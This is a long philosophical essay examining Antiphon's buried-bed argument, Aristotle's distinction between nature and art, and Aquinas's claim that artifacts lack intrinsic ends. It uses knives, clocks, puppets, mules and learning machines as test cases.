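# Antiphon's Buried Bed and the Thomist View That Artifacts Have No Ends of Their Own

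## Nature, art and ends in Aristotle and Aquinas

In the *Physics*, Aristotle reports Antiphon's argument that if a bed were buried and its rotting wood could send up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. Aristotle drew from this a contrast between nature and art, which Thomas Aquinas adopted. Thomists, the philosophers and theologians who work from Aquinas's principles, conclude that an artifact has natural tendencies only through its materials, and that its purpose comes from its maker or user.

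People are unlikely to dispute that a bed has no end of its own. Machines that learn are a harder case, because they develop behavior that no engineer wrote down. Whether the reasoning about the bed also covers them, or a Thomist could grant them some tendency toward a good of their own, depends on a few terms that Aristotle and Aquinas used with some precision. Several of these terms ("matter", "form", "cause", "appetite") look like ordinary English words but mean something rather different.

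### Antiphon, Aristotle, Aquinas and the Thomists

Antiphon was an Athenian of the fifth century BCE, whom historians usually place among the sophists, the professional teachers of argument and public speaking. Michael Gagarin (2005), in *Antiphon (c. 480–411 BCE)*, lists among Antiphon's works a treatise called *Truth*, which survives only in fragments. Scholars still argue over whether he was the same man as Antiphon of Rhamnus, who wrote speeches for litigants, helped lead an oligarchic coup in 411 BCE, and was executed when it failed. The best-known fragment contrasts law and convention with nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) describes the comparison as unfavorable to convention. The bed example seems to draw a similar contrast, with the wood on the side of nature and the carpenter's arrangement on the side of convention.

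Aristotle (384–322 BCE) came from Stagira, a Greek colony in Macedonia, where his father was physician to the king. He reached Athens at seventeen and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aristotle (384 BCE–322 BCE)*, stayed in Plato's Academy for twenty years, until Plato died. His *Physics* is a treatise on things that change, including living things, and on what it takes to explain them, rather than a work of physics in the modern sense.

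Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) was a Dominican friar and theologian. Two of his works matter most for Antiphon's bed. *On the Principles of Nature*, perhaps his earliest, is a short treatise that sets out the vocabulary of matter, form and cause. The other is his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, which the Aquinas Institute dates to about 1268–1269, in Paris. The commentary's second book, *The Principles of Natural Science*, goes through the passage on the bed.

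Aquinas usually paraphrased Aristotle word by word, so a sentence in the commentary may only restate Aristotle's opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars dispute how far such paraphrases show what Aquinas himself thought. The difficulty is small on the forms of artifacts, because Aquinas takes the same position in his own voice in the early treatise.

Thomism has modern adherents as well as medieval ones. Ralph McInerny, for example, published *A First Glance at St. Thomas Aquinas: A Handbook for Peeping Thomists* in 1990. One can work from Aquinas's principles without accepting his astronomy or his four elements, and much of the interest lies in which of his claims hold up without them.

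### Matter and form, substance and accident

McInerny follows an acorn that germinates and grows into an oak, which is then felled, cut into logs and lumber, and made into a house. With a bed in place of the house, the example illustrates nearly all the vocabulary.

When a carpenter cuts and joins timber to make a bed, the wood survives and gains an arrangement it lacked. As McInerny sets out Aristotle's analysis, in every change something survives and gains what it previously lacked. Aristotle calls what survives matter, what it gains form, and the earlier lack privation. The Greek word for matter, *hyle*, originally meant wood, and *morphe*, the word for form, meant shape, so a bed is matter and form in an almost literal sense.

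Outside carpentry, these terms have broader meanings. "Form" covers whatever makes matter actually be something, which may have little to do with its shape. Understanding how broad this meaning is requires the distinction between a substance and an accident. A substance is a thing that exists and is one in its own right, such as a horse or an oak. An accident is a feature that exists only in something else, such as the oak's height, colour or position in the field. "Accident" here does not mean a mishap or a matter of chance. An oak must have some height, but its height is still an accident.

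Forms divide along the same line, into accidental and substantial. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early snow bends a tree's limbs. The tree gains an accidental form, its new shape, but remains the same tree. If the storm kills it, the tree loses its substantial form, the form that made it an oak, and the substance is gone even though a large woody object remains. Aquinas holds that nothing carries over from the living tree to the dead trunk except prime matter, which is matter considered without any form and which never exists on its own. Aristotle had reached the idea of prime matter by analogy, reasoning that what underlies a substance stands to it as wood stands to a bed.

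Eleonore Stump's *Aquinas* (2003) distinguishes substantial forms from accidental ones. A substantial form organizes prime matter, and its arrival is the generation of a new thing of a definite kind. An accidental form organizes something already complete and only alters it, by giving it a further property. Stump also tells the two apart by removing the form in thought and seeing what remains. If the bed loses its arrangement, the timber is still there, as complete as before, whereas if the oak loses its substantial form and no other replaces it, nothing actual remains.

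The soul is the substantial form of a living thing. An oak therefore has a soul, meaning whatever in the oak makes it a living thing of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Aquinas still thought plants were as material as rocks.

An artifact is a thing that someone makes by arranging existing materials for a purpose. Aquinas holds that all artificial forms are accidental, and Stump concludes from this that no artifact is a substance. That conclusion rests on an argument rather than on the meaning of the word "artifact", so a critic can accept every definition above and still reject it.

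### The four causes

"Cause" has a wider meaning in Aristotle than in modern English. It covers four kinds of answer to the question "why?", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests that it can help to think of a cause as a type of explanation. Of the four, only the efficient cause is close to the modern meaning.

| Cause | What it picks out | In the bed | In the oak |
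|---|---|---|---|
| Material | what the thing comes from and still consists of | the timber | the matter of root, trunk and leaf |
| Formal | what makes it the kind of thing it is | the arrangement of frame and legs | the substantial form of an oak |
| Efficient | where the change starts | the carpenter | the parent tree that bore the acorn |
| Final | what the thing or process is for | a place to sleep | the full-grown, living oak |

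The oak and the bed differ in how far their causes coincide, which the table does not show. Aquinas observes that in natural generation the formal, final and efficient causes can coincide, as when an olive tree produces an olive tree. The oak's substantial form is also the end of its growth, and the parent tree, though a separate individual, has a form of the same kind. The bed's causes coincide only partly. Its arrangement is both its form and the carpenter's aim, but the carpenter is not the same kind of thing as the bed.

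### In its own right, or through its material

Nature, in Aristotle's sense, is a source of change and rest that is inside a thing and belongs to it in its own right. Change here includes movement from place to place, growth and shrinkage, and alteration, as when a leaf turns brown. In *The Principles of Natural Science*, Aquinas explains that the source need not produce the change itself. The heaviness of earth, for him, is only an inbuilt readiness to be moved downward.

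The last part of the definition matters most. Aquinas's Latin for "in its own right" is *per se*, and its opposite is *per accidens*, "by coincidence". His example of the latter is a doctor who builds a house. The man builds because he is a builder, and he happens to be a doctor too, so calling him a doctor identifies him correctly but doesn't explain how he built the house.

Something similar can hold between a thing and its material. McInerny says that a man, his dog and a geranium will all fall if dropped. People attribute the fall to matter, whereas they think a person laughs because of the specific kind of thing she is. An oak likewise falls when it is sawn through, as any heavy object would, but it bears acorns because it is an oak.

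A change belongs to a thing in its own right when it happens because of what the thing is. It belongs to the thing only through its material when it happens because of what the thing is made of, and would happen to the same material in a different arrangement. McInerny counts both sorts of change as natural to a natural thing, including the oak's fall. Aristotle allows artifacts only the second sort. A bed, as a bed, has "no innate impulse to change", and it has one only insofar as it happens to be made of natural material.

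### Ends, goods and appetite

An end is that for the sake of which something exists or happens. Aristotle finds ends in plants, which send their roots down for nourishment and grow leaves to shade the fruit. He also finds them in the work of craftsmen, who choose material to suit the product's function. An intrinsic end is one that a thing tends toward because of its own form, while an extrinsic end is one that it serves only because a maker or user directs it there. On the Thomist account, the oak's growth to maturity is an intrinsic end and the bed's usefulness for sleeping is an extrinsic one.

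Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic ends, and so, to some extent, does Aquinas's. He says that the form of a knife is the end of the process of making it, and that cutting is the end of the knife. Calling cutting "the end of the knife" sounds as though cutting belongs to the knife in the way that growth belongs to the oak, but it can equally mean that cutting is what people want knives for. The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are useful because they separate these two meanings.

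Aquinas uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in a different sense in *On the Principles of Nature*, where he calls matter and form intrinsic causes because they are constituents of the thing, and the efficient cause and the end extrinsic causes because they lie outside it. In this sense every end is extrinsic, the oak's as well as the bed's. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic ends instead concerns where a thing's direction comes from. A reader who confuses the two senses will wrongly conclude that Aquinas denies that oaks have ends of their own.

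The idea of an intrinsic end is closely tied to that of a thing's own good, which is whatever completes or preserves the thing for its own sake, as distinct from what makes it useful to others. Rain is good for an oak in this sense. Varnish is also "good for" a bed, but the Thomist will say that it benefits the person who sleeps there and serves no good of the bed's own.

"Appetite" is the term most likely to mislead. Aquinas uses "natural appetite" for a thing's built-in tendency toward what suits it, which implies no feeling or awareness. An oak has an appetite for water but does not feel thirst. Even "intend" can have this minimal sense. Aquinas writes that for a natural agent to intend an end is simply to have a natural inclination towards it. A Thomist who was certain that a machine feels nothing would therefore still have to work out whether it has an appetite in this sense, that is,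 whether it tends toward anything in its own right.

### Learning systems

A learning system is a machine that gets its behaviour from the adjustment of internal numbers to data or reward, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote one by one. To make a spam filter, for example, people run a procedure that adjusts the filter's numbers until its classifications match a large set of mail that people have already sorted. The makers choose the mail, the procedure and the standard of success, but the filter may still rely on patterns that none of them had noticed. In Aristotle's and Aquinas's terms, it begins as an artifact like the bed, because people made it from existing materials for a purpose of their own.

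## Why a bed falls as wood and not as a bed

Aristotle introduces the bed at the start of Book II of the *Physics*, a few lines before he reports Antiphon's argument. He is discussing nature and mentions beds and coats only as examples of things that lack a nature. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, argues that readers can still draw an account of artifacts from the book, and that this account fits the one in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*.

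### The natural things and the definition

Aristotle begins with the things that exist by nature. These are animals and their parts, plants, and the "simple bodies", which for him are earth, fire, air and water. Other things exist from other causes, and in *The Principles of Natural Science* Aquinas names two of these, art and chance. Aristotle groups water with animals because everything that exists by nature has a source of motion and rest within itself. Natural things need not all change in the same ways. Aquinas mentions growth, for instance, only for animals and plants.

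Aristotle holds that a bed has an inner source of change only through its material, and "just to that extent". The quoted words make this a strong claim, because they rule out any inner source of change that belongs to the bed as a bed.

His definition of nature requires the source of change to be inside the thing, to belong to it in its own right, and to belong to it first of all. Aquinas reconstructs the reasoning as a short argument. Natural things differ from other things by having a nature, and they differ only by having a source of change inside them, so a nature must be that source. He then explains the definition phrase by phrase. The definition includes rest because a thing that naturally travels to a place also naturally stays there, as he thinks fire does after it has risen. The phrase "in the thing" excludes artifacts.

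Because the source must belong to the thing "first of all," Aquinas holds that an animal falls because of whichever element predominates in its body, not because it is an animal.

So falling does not distinguish beds from horses. The supposed difference is that a horse does some things, such as digesting, because it is a horse, whereas nothing a bed does happens because it is a bed. Establishing this would take a survey of the bed's changes, not just dropping it, and a single exception would refute the claim.

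Aquinas would say that the bed falls because of the earth in its wood, so strictly it does not fall as wood either. A physicist would say that it falls because it has mass, as all ordinary objects do. This modern explanation relies on a property even less specific to beds, so it does not weaken Aristotle's argument.

Aristotle declines to prove that nature exists. He says that anyone who tries is like a man blind from birth reasoning about colours, who has the words but no thought to go with them. Aquinas agrees, and criticizes the Persian philosopher Avicenna for wanting a proof. But he adds that only the existence of natural things is obvious, not the nature of each thing or the source of its motion. So someone who finds it obvious that oaks have natures and beds do not has no right to the same confidence about a machine she has never examined.

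### The doctor who cures himself

A bed contains the source of its own fall, because it is made of wood. So a source of change can be inside a thing without being that thing's nature. Aristotle explains what else is required with the example of a doctor who cures himself. The cause of the man's recovery is in him, but he has the art of medicine as a doctor and recovers as a patient. These roles are distinct, since usually one person does the curing and another recovers.

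Aquinas contrasts the doctor with fire, which he thought rises because it is light. The body that is light is always the same body that rises. So, as a rough test, a change does not belong to a thing in its own right if the source of the change could just as well have been in something else.

Aristotle says more generally that no artifact has in itself the source of its own making. The source of a house, for example, is in the builder. Aquinas says in his commentary on the *Metaphysics* that art is in something other than the artifact.

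The fact that a bed does not make itself does not establish that a finished bed has no source of change of its own. The doctor and the house support only the claim about making. A horse does not make itself either, and Aristotle writes in *On the Generation of Animals* that nothing generates itself, though once it exists it makes itself grow. An artifact's origin in a workshop therefore does not settle what it does afterwards, and the claim about the finished bed needs separate support.

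### Active and passive sources

Aquinas illustrates that claim with a knife, which has a source of downward motion in it because it is iron and not because it is a knife. He then raises the difficulty that when fire heats water, the whole source of the change seems to be the fire. If natural changes can come entirely from outside, an inner source can hardly distinguish natural things from beds.

Some of Aquinas's predecessors answered that matter contains an incomplete beginning of the new form, which assists the outside agent. Aquinas rejects this because a thing acts only insofar as it is actually something, and a beginning of a form is only an aptitude for becoming something. Even a complete form would not assist the agent, because the whole thing acts, not its form, and a whole can alter itself only if one part alters another.

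Aquinas's own answer is that the inner source of motion may be active or passive. It is active when a thing's nature is to move something, and passive when its nature is to be moved. The passive source is the thing's matter. A change with an outside cause is still natural when the matter has what he calls a natural potency for it, meaning its own capacity for that form and motion. For this reason he counts the turning of the heavens as natural, although a separate being turns them. Even a falling stone does not move itself. Whatever produced the stone moved it, by giving it the form from which falling follows.

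After this concession, an outside cause is not enough to show that a change is artificial. McInerny says that artificial changes come from outside in the narrower sense that they require a human being to intervene. Aquinas instead says that making an artifact is not natural because the material, though present in the product, has no natural potency for the product's form.

That is puzzling at first, since iron can become a knife. "Natural potency" has to mean more than a bare possibility, but Aquinas doesn't say here what more it means. A passage of the *Metaphysics*, reproduced in the essay *Nature and Techne*, may help. Aristotle asks why health sometimes comes about without a doctor, while a house never comes about without a builder. He answers that some matter can move itself in the way the product requires, while other matter can move itself only in other ways. A sick body can recover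 unaided. Stones can roll down a hill, but they do not stack themselves into walls. On this reading, iron has a natural potency for rust, which damp air will bring out, but none for being a knife.

### A dropped laptop

Suppose someone knocks a running laptop off a garden table and leaves it in the wet grass. It falls, gives off heat, displays a page until the battery dies, and corrodes over the following weeks. For each of these, we can ask whether the same materials would have done the same as a mere heap.

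A laptop's fall is easy to explain by its materials, since a heap of the same aluminium, glass and plastic would have fallen in the same way. Corrosion is nearly as easy to explain this way, because the screws rust and the copper contacts tarnish as they would in a drawer, although the design of the case affects where the water gets in. The materials corrode even though this ruins the laptop, which suggests that their tendencies have nothing to do with what the laptop is for.

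The laptop's design explains only part of its warming. The sun heats the case as it would any piece of metal, and here the laptop is as passive as Aquinas's water. The processor also heats up because current meets resistance in it, as it would in a loop of wire across the battery, but the circuit determines where the heat appears and how much there is.

Displaying a page fails the test, because the heap would display nothing. A Thomist will still deny that the laptop displays the page in its own right, and can reasonably reply that each step uses a power that belongs to some material. Liquid crystals, for example, turn in an electric field whatever device they are in. Engineers arranged the materials so that the steps together produce a pattern of light and dark, which is a page only to people who can read.

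I'd call that a fair description, were it not that it changes the meaning of "through its material".

It originally covered changes the material would undergo in any arrangement, but now it also covers changes that depend on the arrangement. The same problem arises with a much simpler artifact.

### The edge of a knife

A knife falls because it is iron, but it cuts because it is sharp. If someone melts it down, the iron remains but no longer cuts. Cutting therefore looks like something the knife does as a knife.

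Aquinas replies most directly in an article on amulets in his *Summa theologiae*, *Whether observances directed to the alteration of bodies*. He considers whether engraved images could draw hidden powers from the stars, as he and his contemporaries believed natural bodies did. He answers that natural bodies get their powers from their substantial forms, but that the forms of artifacts come from the craftsman's idea and are "nothing else but composition, order and shape", so artifacts have natural powers only through their matter. He adds that shape is not a source of natural action. He concludes that if such images have any effect, demons produce it, but his principle about shape doesn't depend on that conclusion.

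Aquinas applies a similar principle to a saw in *De operationibus occultis naturae*, a letter to a knight about the hidden workings of nature. Sawing is mainly the carpenter's action, and it is the saw's only while the carpenter moves it. The saw keeps no power to cut once the carpenter stops. As evidence, Aquinas notes that a saw resting against a plank does not cut it, whereas every magnet attracts iron and rhubarb purges whenever someone takes it.

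The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a knife that slides off a counter can cut a foot with nobody holding it. Aquinas could say that the weight of the iron moved the knife, but then cutting does not require a craftsman. A saw also keeps the shape of its teeth after use, so a sharp saw differs from a blunt one even while both hang on the wall. Aquinas needs to show that this shape is not itself a source of action.

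Aquinas is right that shape supplies no force, though he would be wrong if he meant that it explains nothing. Suppose a hand presses a steel bar against a loaf with a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. If the flat of the bar touches the loaf over 500 square millimetres, the pressure is 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. If the bar has an edge that touches the loaf over only half a square millimetre, the pressure is 100 newtons per square millimetre, a thousand times greater, and the crust gives way. All of the force still comes from the hand, and the hardness of the steel keeps the edge from crumpling. An edge of the same shape made of butter would not cut the crust.

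Natural things can cut too. A flint that frost has split can have an excellent edge, though nobody made it. This counts against the idea that a knife cuts because it is a product of art, but it also shows that what a thing can do may depend on its shape as well as its material, even among natural things.

Aquinas can't rely on the quicker reply that a nature causes change in the thing that has it, while cutting is a change in the bread. He traces the magnet's pull on other pieces of iron to the magnet's own form. He gives a better argument in the same letter, where he credits the magnet with a power from its own form because the powers of its elements cannot account for the pull. There is no such reason to credit a knife with a power from its own form, because the hardness of the steel, the geometry of the edge and a push completely account for the cutting. The laptop's display needs a much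 longer explanation of the same kind.

However, this reply seems to undermine Aquinas's example of a thing with a power of its own, the magnet. Physicists now explain the magnet's pull by the alignment of electrons within the iron, which is an explanation from material and arrangement. If such an explanation is enough to show that the knife has no power of its own, it seems to show the same about the magnet.

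### Puppets and clocks

Unlike knives and saws, some machines seem to move themselves. In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle describes automatic puppets that a tiny movement sets going, as levers come loose and strike twisted strings. He also mentions a toy wagon that runs in a circle because its wheels are unequal, even though the child riding it pushes it straight ahead. No such puppets survive. Bowe (2020), in *Alexander's Metaphysics Commentary and Some Scholastic Understandings of Automata*, quotes Martha Nussbaum's reconstruction, in which a puppeteer untied a cable or freed a peg and the puppet went through a complicated series of motions without further direction.

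Aristotle mentions the puppets because he thinks animals resemble them, with bones for levers and tendons for strings. He says they differ in that the puppets' parts do not change in quality, while an animal's parts swell with heat and shrink with cold. Sensations or even ideas can cause these changes, which is why people shudder at a frightening thought. That difference no longer holds, since the metal strip in an old thermostat works a switch by bending as it warms.

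Aristotle uses the puppets again in *On the Generation of Animals*, where he asks how a father can shape an embryo that he is no longer touching. The parts of an automatic machine, he says, have a sort of potentiality for motion while at rest. An outside force moves the first part, which moves the next, so the force acts on later parts without touching them. Since Aristotle models a natural process on a machine here, a start from outside cannot be what makes the puppet artificial. He locates the difference in the form. An artifact such as a puppet does not come from another of its kind, and the art that shapes it exists in something else. In a natural thing such as a horse, the movement that shapes it is in the thing itself and comes from a parent that already has the form.

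Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, examines both passages and concludes that Aristotle's distinction between nature and art holds, because even a complex automaton has no purpose apart from its creator's interests. He may well be right, but his argument is about purposes, whereas the opening of Book II distinguishes them by the source of a thing's changes. If a defender must appeal to purposes to answer the puppet case, the source of change is not enough to distinguish nature from art.

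Aquinas mentions clocks in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, another article of the *Summa theologiae*. The article considers a hound that is chasing a stag and comes to three roads. The hound sniffs at two, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that a mover's power shows in what it moves. An arrow flies at the target as though it had reason, because the archer does, and the same is true of clocks and all the machines that people build. Natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art, so the hound's behaviour shows an order that the hound did not reason out.

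This passage does not answer the objection about self-moving machines, because it concerns where the order in a movement comes from, not whether a clock has a source of motion inside it. It also treats the clock and the hound alike. If it showed that clocks have no source of change of their own, it would show the same about dogs, which Aquinas certainly did not believe.

Aquinas comes closer to the objection in the *Summa contra Gentiles*. Bowe reports that he says there that only things with souls move themselves, so the stars could not give self-movement to anything lifeless. Aquinas has in mind statues that supposedly moved or spoke by magic. Bowe thinks he probably didn't know of the mechanical figures in Seville, which date from the middle of the thirteenth century and ran on a winding mechanism. In any case, the objector denies that only things with souls move themselves, and Aquinas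 simply asserts it.

A better reply is to consider what moves the parts of the clock. In a water clock, water runs down because it is heavy, as it would run out of a bucket, and the arrangement of the parts makes its descent turn a pointer at a steady rate. The source of motion is inside the clock in the way that medical skill was inside the sick doctor, and it could have worked just as well from outside. The same is true of a robot that replaces its own damaged arm. It has the skill because it is a repairer and gets the new arm because it was broken, and it could have fitted the arm to another robot.

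This reply may also count against animals. A frog's muscle will twitch in a dish when a current passes through it, so the source of that motion can be separated from the frog too. Aquinas himself held that nothing alters itself unless one of its parts acts on another, so he cannot deny that a robot moves itself just because its motor moves its arm. He has to say that the frog's muscle and leg belong to one thing, and that the robot's motor and arm do not. Aristotle had already written in the *Physics* that each thing with a nature is a substance. Whether a machine can move itself in the required sense therefore depends on whether it could be a single substance, which Aquinas denies of every artifact.

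## Antiphon's buried bed and Aristotle's reply

After defining nature, Aristotle asks whether a thing's nature is its matter or its form. He discusses Antiphon's bed twice, first as evidence for matter and then in an argument for form.

In the first passage from the *Physics*, Aristotle reports some thinkers' view that a thing's nature is its immediate material, considered without any arrangement. Wood would then be the nature of a bed, and bronze the nature of a statue. Antiphon offered the buried bed as a sign of this, since if its rotting wood gained the power to send up a shoot, it would produce wood and not a bed. On this view, the arrangement the carpenter gave the wood is only an accident, and the bed's substance is the wood, which lasts throughout.

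About a page later, Aristotle observes that "man is born from man, but not bed from bed". He thinks this is why people deny that the shape is the bed's nature, since a bed that sprouted would produce wood. But he replies that if this makes the bed's shape a product of art, then by the same principle a man's shape is his nature, because man is born from man.

### What Antiphon wrote

Aristotle does not say which of Antiphon's works the bed comes from. Freeman (1948), in *Ancilla to the Pre-Socratic Philosophers*, assigns it to the treatise *Truth*, partly on the evidence of a dictionary entry. Mouzala (2019), in *Simplicius on the principal meaning of physis in Aristotle’s Physics II. 1–3*, explains that the ancient lexicographer Harpocration quotes a phrase from the first book of *Truth* about the rotting of the wood coming to life. The nineteenth-century scholar Hermann Sauppe reconstructed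 Antiphon's sentence around this phrase.

Antiphon probably wrote about the bed, the rot and the wood, but probably without the terms "accident" and "substance". According to Mouzala, Gerard Pendrick, who edited the fragments in 2002, thinks Aristotle read into the argument a clearer distinction between matter and form than any pre-Socratic philosopher is likely to have drawn. Mouzala also doubts that the statue comes from Antiphon, since Aristotle attaches his name only to the bed. Still, Freeman lists two isolated words from *Truth*, one for the arrangement of the whole universe and one for what is still unarranged, so Antiphon had at least thought about arrangement.

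His purpose is easier to guess from the much longer fragment on law and nature, which survives on papyrus from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt. There he says that the dictates of law rest on agreement, whereas those of nature are what Ostwald (1990), in *Nomos and Phusis in Antiphon's Peri Alêtheias*, translates as "natural growths". Someone who breaks the law unseen escapes shame and punishment, but someone who violates nature suffers the same harm whether or not anyone sees it, because the harm does not depend on opinion. Ostwald dates the treatise to around the 420s BCE and considers the remark about agreement the earliest surviving explicit Greek statement of a contract theory of law.

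Burial affects the bed roughly as the absence of witnesses affects the law. With the carpenter and the sleeper gone, nobody maintains the arrangement, and Antiphon asks what will continue without them. This connection is a guess, and Ostwald might resist it, because he thinks Antiphon had no interest in nature outside human beings. Ostwald's view fits the papyrus, but it doesn't fit the bed very well, or the fragments in Freeman's list about moonlight and the saltiness of the sea.

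Scholars also disagree about how hostile Antiphon was to law. According to Magoja's *Nómos, phýsis y sus relaciones*, some interpreters find outright opposition between law and nature, some find only a tension, and others think the two can complement each other. On the last reading, Antiphon could have traced the bed's shape to convention without thinking less of the shape.

It is also unclear what the sprout was supposed to prove. Pendrick and Mouzala think Antiphon's point was that wood can grow by itself and a carpenter's arrangement of it cannot. Mouzala thinks Aristotle shifted the emphasis to persistence. Sean Kelsey, whom she quotes, thinks Antiphon himself was interested in persistence and looked for a thing's nature in what survives its destruction. The disagreement affects the argument as well as its history, because a test of growth and a test of persistence do not always pick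 out the same nature.

### The argument step by step

Aquinas reconstructs the reasoning in *The Principles of Natural Science*. With the steps he leaves implicit written in, it runs as follows.

1. If the wood of a buried bed could germinate, it would produce wood and not a bed.
2. Nature generates what is like itself.
3. So the nature in the bed belongs to the wood and not to the arrangement.
4. A thing's substance is what remains while its other features come and go.
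5. In a bed, the wood remains while the arrangement comes and goes.
6. So the wood is the bed's substance, and the arrangement is an accident.
7. Every natural thing is related to some underlying material as the bed is related to its wood.
8. So the forms of natural things are accidents too, and their nature and substance is their material.

After the sixth step, the argument moves from beds to everything else. In an example that Aristotle gives and Aquinas explains, bronze and gold are related to water as a statue is to bronze, because whatever melts seemed to be a kind of water. Bone and wood are related to earth in the same way. The early philosophers repeated this reasoning until they reached a material that was not made of anything else. Some said it was earth, and others said it was fire, air, water or a combination. They held that this material was the whole of substance, that everything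 else was a condition it was in, and that it was eternal while other things endlessly came into being and perished. On this view, a horse is a temporary state of some earth and water, much as a bed is a temporary state of some timber.

Aquinas credits the extension to Antiphon, but Aristotle names him only when discussing the bed and attributes the rest to an unspecified "they".

Aquinas also explains how the early philosophers went wrong. They lacked the idea of prime matter, so they took some perceptible body, such as water, to be the ultimate material of things. Water is already something actual, so any form it took on could only be an accident. Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, gives a similar diagnosis of Aristotle's opponents. In her view, they drew conclusions about nature from artificial examples, wrongly assuming that a horse is put together like a bed.

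### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle accepts what Antiphon says about the bed, but he applies the principle that nature generates its like to living things and gets the opposite result. A foal's flesh comes from milk and grass, and very little of it was ever part of its parents, but it gets the form of a horse from them. If the bed's shape is not a nature because beds do not produce beds, then the form of a horse is a nature because horses do produce horses. Aquinas distinguishes the two by origin, saying that a form belongs to art if it doesn't arise through germination and is a nature if it arises through generation.

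Aristotle gives three other arguments that form is nature, or is more properly called nature than matter is. One is an analogy with art. We would not say that timber has anything of the carpenter's art in it if it could become a bed but has not yet become one. Likewise, what could become flesh or bone does not have the nature of flesh or bone until it acquires the form by which we define them.

Another argument is that a thing is more properly what it is when it actually exists than when it could exist. A horse's form makes it actually a horse, whereas its matter makes it only potentially one.

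The remaining argument depends on the word for nature, *physis*, which can also mean growth or birth. Doctoring is named after the art of medicine, where it starts, and leads to something else, health. Growth is different, because we describe a growing thing by what it is growing into. A sapling is growing into an oak, and being an oak is its form, so its form is the nature it is growing toward. Aquinas adds that we name an action after its source, and the undergoing of an action after the point where it ends.

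These three arguments would probably not persuade Antiphon. He could agree that we call something a bed or a bone only once it has a certain arrangement, but reply that naming is a convention. The argument from growth also relies on a fact about Greek and Latin vocabulary. The argument from reproduction is better, because the opponents have already accepted its main premise.

Aquinas concludes that Antiphon is right to call matter a nature, since it helps to constitute the substance of every natural thing, but wrong to call all forms accidents. He adds that the whole composed of matter and form, such as a man, exists by nature but is not itself a nature.

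Aquinas rejects Antiphon's account of horses but keeps his account of beds, including the claim that the bed's form is an accident. Whether the argument supports that account of beds therefore matters to Thomists, though they are usually more interested in its failure with horses.

### Simplicius and Scharle on what the sprout proves

According to Mouzala, Simplicius, who wrote a commentary on the *Physics* in the sixth century CE, thought the sprout proves the reverse of what Antiphon wanted. Antiphon offered it as evidence that matter persists, but Simplicius thought it shows form coming from form, as man comes from man and wood from wood. Although wood is matter in relation to the bed, it has a form of its own.

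He supports this by distinguishing prime matter, which lacks form in itself, from bronze and wood, which lack form only in relation to a statue or bed that someone might make of them. So the opponents' description of wood as "without arrangement" is correct only from the carpenter's point of view. To a carpenter, an oak plank has no shape yet, but it already has a grain, a density and a history as part of a tree.

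Scharle focuses on a different feature of "man from man", its regularity. Builders regularly produce houses, so regularity alone does not distinguish nature from art. On her reading, nature is distinctive because one coming-to-be leads to another of the same kind, as when an animal generates offspring that will themselves generate offspring.

Scharle uses this to interpret a later argument in the *Physics*. An opponent who draws on Empedocles suggests that teeth might have come up sharp in front and broad behind by coincidence, and that animals with such teeth survived because the arrangement happened to suit them. Aristotle answers that natural things come about always or for the most part, whereas coincidences do not, and he notes that nobody considers rain in winter a coincidence. Many commentators think he assumes what he needs to prove. Scharle defends him by pointing out that winter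 rain is part of a cycle, in which water falls when the sun recedes and rises as vapor when it returns, while summer rain leads to nothing further. The opponent already grants that winter rain is no coincidence, and he also thinks that the animals that survive go on generating, so he should grant that their generation is not a coincidence either.

Simplicius and Scharle agree that the sprout counts in favor of form, but they would classify some cases, such as rain, differently. When wood comes from wood or man from man, one thing passes its form to another, and rain does not have offspring in that sense. Scharle can include rain because she requires only a continuing cycle. She admits that her position is unusual, since most scholars think Aristotle found ends only in plants and animals, or in the elements only insofar as these contribute to living things. Mariska Leunissen objects that the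 sun's retreat, which makes the water fall, does not act for the sake of that outcome. Scharle replies that a nature can be for the sake of an end without being an efficient cause.

### Persistence and reproduction

Reproduction supports the third step of Antiphon's argument, and persistence supports the sixth. The two look like a single idea in the bed example because the same wood outlasts the arrangement and sprouts. In other examples, what persists need not be what reproduces.

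Rotten wood ends up as soil. If substance is whatever remains, then wood is no more a substance than the bed was, and the early philosophers were consistent in going on from wood to earth. But Antiphon expects the buried bed to send up wood, not soil. If a thing's nature is what generates its like, the search for that nature should stop at wood, so the thought experiment that introduces the theory of the elements counts against it.

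Persistence is also unreliable on its own, because what persists depends on the change. While a carpenter is making a bed, the timber stays and the shape changes. But if the owner replaces one worn slat or leg every year, eventually none of the original wood is left and only the arrangement remains. Living things replace their material in this way all the time, so persistence would often favor form. Objecting that the repaired bed is not really the same bed already assumes that the wood is what matters.

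The burial is an awkward example of persistence because the wood persists through "the process of making", in the words of one translation of the *Physics*, but not through rotting.

### Stones, mules and willow stakes

Reproduction is a better test, but it fails if treated as necessary for having a nature. Stones do not reproduce, yet earth is one of Aristotle's natural things. Scharle's cycles may help with water and air, and rock also has a cycle, wearing down into sediment and hardening into rock again. But no stone brings this about, and a pebble that never entered such a cycle would still fall.

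Mules are a more serious problem. A mule comes from a horse and a donkey, not from another mule, and is almost always sterile. Yet it grows, digests and heals as other animals do, and nobody would call its form a product of art. Aristotle usually allows for exceptions by saying that nature acts "always or for the most part". That accounts for a barren mare but not for mules, because infertility is normal for them.

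The natural conclusion is that reproduction is sufficient but not necessary for a form to be a nature. If a form regularly passes from parent to offspring, that is good evidence that it is a nature, but very little follows if it does not. This is enough for Aristotle's reply about human beings. The claim about beds, however, infers that a bed's form is not a nature because beds do not come from beds, and mules are a counterexample to that inference.

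Another difficulty is that the shoot that comes up is a young tree, with bark, leaves and roots, rather than a length of timber. Fresh willow does sprout this way, and a gardener who drives willow stakes into damp ground may find willows there the next year. Antiphon's "wood" covers both the tree and the planks, which makes it easy to overlook that the tree has much more form than the planks do.

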